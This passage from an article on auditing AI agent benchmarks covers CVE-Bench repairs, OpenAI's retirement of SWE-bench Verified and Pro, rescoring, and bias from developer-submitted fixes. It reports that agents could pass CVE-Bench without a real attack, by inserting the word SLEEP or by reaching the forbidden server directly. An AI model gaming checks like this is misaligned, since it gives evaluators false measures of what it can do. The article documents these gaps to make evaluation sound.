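Neither account reports how the fixes changed scores. Liu's regrading of old airline conversations gives some idea of their effect, since EvalScope's documentation identifies τ³-bench as version 1.0.0 of the *τ²-Bench* software.

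The revision of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites, mainly lowered scores, whereas most of the repairs described so far mainly raised them. Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to the benchmark and corrected two faults that let agents pass without a successful attack.

The first involved *time-based SQL injection*, in which an attacker slips a command into a database query and learns about the data from how long the reply takes. The attacker uses the command SLEEP to make the database pause if a certain condition is true. The checker searched the database log for the word SLEEP, which didn't prove that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This flaw had inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

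In the other attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Trial runs passed suspiciously often, and the team found that agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same internal network. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues summarize the improvement as a 33% absolute reduction in overestimated performance. This seems to be the rounded SQL figure, not the combined effect of both repairs. Some of the team had also helped create CVE-Bench, so people without their knowledge of the benchmark might have found the faults less easily.

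BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit both suggest repairs, but Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each one. A repair can change what a task measures. For the task with the discarded samples, the task's author could add an instruction to the request to discard them, which would test whether the agent follows it, or change the reference solution to keep all the samples, which would test a different analysis.

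### Filtering to a clean subset

Removing suspect tasks is faster than repairing them and doesn't require anyone to decide what the right answer is. Princeton HAL took this approach with its 26-task airline subset and still shows the full version on a separate page.

A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. For an agent that passes 80% of tasks, the standard error is about 5.7 points with 50 tasks and 7.8 points with 26. If the defects were concentrated in certain kinds of request, the remaining tasks may also no longer represent the original range of work.

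Filtering is most useful as a temporary measure while someone works on repairs. It also suits tasks whose original purpose is unclear, since repairing them would mean writing new tasks.

### OpenAI's two retirements

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests, and models had been exposed to some of the answers. Repairs could have fixed the tests but could not have undone that exposure.

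OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, mainly because it had found less contamination there. It had not yet done the detailed audit that later found about 30% of the tasks broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after the recommendation. One commenter reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. They had contacted the maintainers but received no reply.

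OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after mid-June 2026, at least three and a half months after making it. This date follows from a report by The Decoder, which says that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. OpenAI didn't name a replacement this time but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 immediately rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro. The agents hadn't changed, so anyone following the index needed to know about the new test.

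Retiring a benchmark makes sense when its answers have leaked widely or nobody maintains it. But a new benchmark isn't necessarily more valid than an old one, and its defects are less well known. Auditing even 50 random SWE-bench Pro tasks before it was recommended would probably have revealed the problem, since about 15 of them would be broken at the rate OpenAI later estimated.

### Correcting only the failures

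Many audits start with failed attempts, which can make a score less accurate. Suppose a checker marks 400 of an agent's 500 attempts as passes, but 20 of the passes and 20 of the failures are wrong. The agent's score of 80% is still correct because the errors cancel out. If reviewers examine only the failures and correct those 20 errors, the score rises to 84%.

Auditors can avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of passes. If they check 60 passes and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passes are wrong. They can also run agents that do nothing or try to cheat, to find tasks that can be passed without doing the work.

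An even-handed correction should sometimes lower scores, as it did on CVE-Bench. ScienceAgentBench released a corrected version after checking issues that BenchGuard had flagged. A small Qwen model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while a specially trained version of the model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure.

### Comparing old and new scores

Repairs also make it harder to track progress, because a new model's higher score may come partly from the repairs.

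Clear release labels help readers avoid accidentally comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark. Rerunning every agent would make the scores comparable again, but it can be expensive, and companies withdraw old models. Evaluators can often rescore stored attempts instead. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the files an agent produced into a separate container for grading and keeps them, so a corrected test can run on them later.

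Evaluators can rescore old runs if a repair changes only the answer key or checker. For example, they could correct the total in the τ²-bench flight task and grade the old conversations again. If the repair changes something the agent would have responded to, the agent has to attempt the task again. For example, the conversation could go differently once a customer's script names the right credit card.

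The rescoring software can also have faults, like the one Liu found when regrading telecom conversations. A sensible precaution is to rescore the attempts under the old rules first. If this doesn't reproduce the published scores, scores under the new rules aren't reliable.

### Removing hard tasks that are valid

Removing flagged tasks can make a benchmark easier as well as cleaner, because auditors tend to flag tasks that agents fail. Auditing tools also make mistakes. If 73% to 91% of major findings are right and each flagged task has one major finding, removing 100 flagged tasks would discard 9 to 27 valid ones.

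To limit this, Auto Benchmark Audit's instructions don't count difficulty as a defect. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing scores with and without the flagged tasks, so readers can see how much the filter changes them. An expert could then review the removed tasks and restore the valid ones.

### Model developers who repair their own tests

Companies also help correct benchmarks that rank their own models. Anthropic contributed to the τ³-bench fixes, and Terminal-Bench thanks the company for help with version 2.1. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, contributed to 11 of that version's 28 task fixes.

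Corrections reported by developers can bias a ranking even if every correction is right, because a developer is most likely to notice the tasks that its own model fails. Suppose a 300-task benchmark contains 30 tasks with wrong keys, and two equally good models each fail 20 of them, with ten in common. If only the first model's developer reports the 20 tasks its model failed, and their keys are corrected, that model gains 20 passes and the other gains ten. The first model then leads by 3.3 points.

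Excluding these companies would also have drawbacks, because they run the benchmarks more often than almost anyone else and have the trajectories and staff to find faults. A wrong key is wrong no matter who reports it, and if the maintainers publish each proposed fix with a justification, outsiders can check it against the policy.

The evidence from Terminal-Bench 2.1 is fairly reassuring, because Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, but part of its larger gain may have come from restoring a package that Claude Code needed, which would correct a real disadvantage.

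Maintainers can reduce the remaining bias by inviting corrections from every developer on the leaderboard and applying them all in one release. They can also have independent reviewers audit a random sample of tasks without knowing which models passed them. In the example with 30 wrong keys, correcting the ten tasks that only the second model had failed would make the two models' scores equal again.
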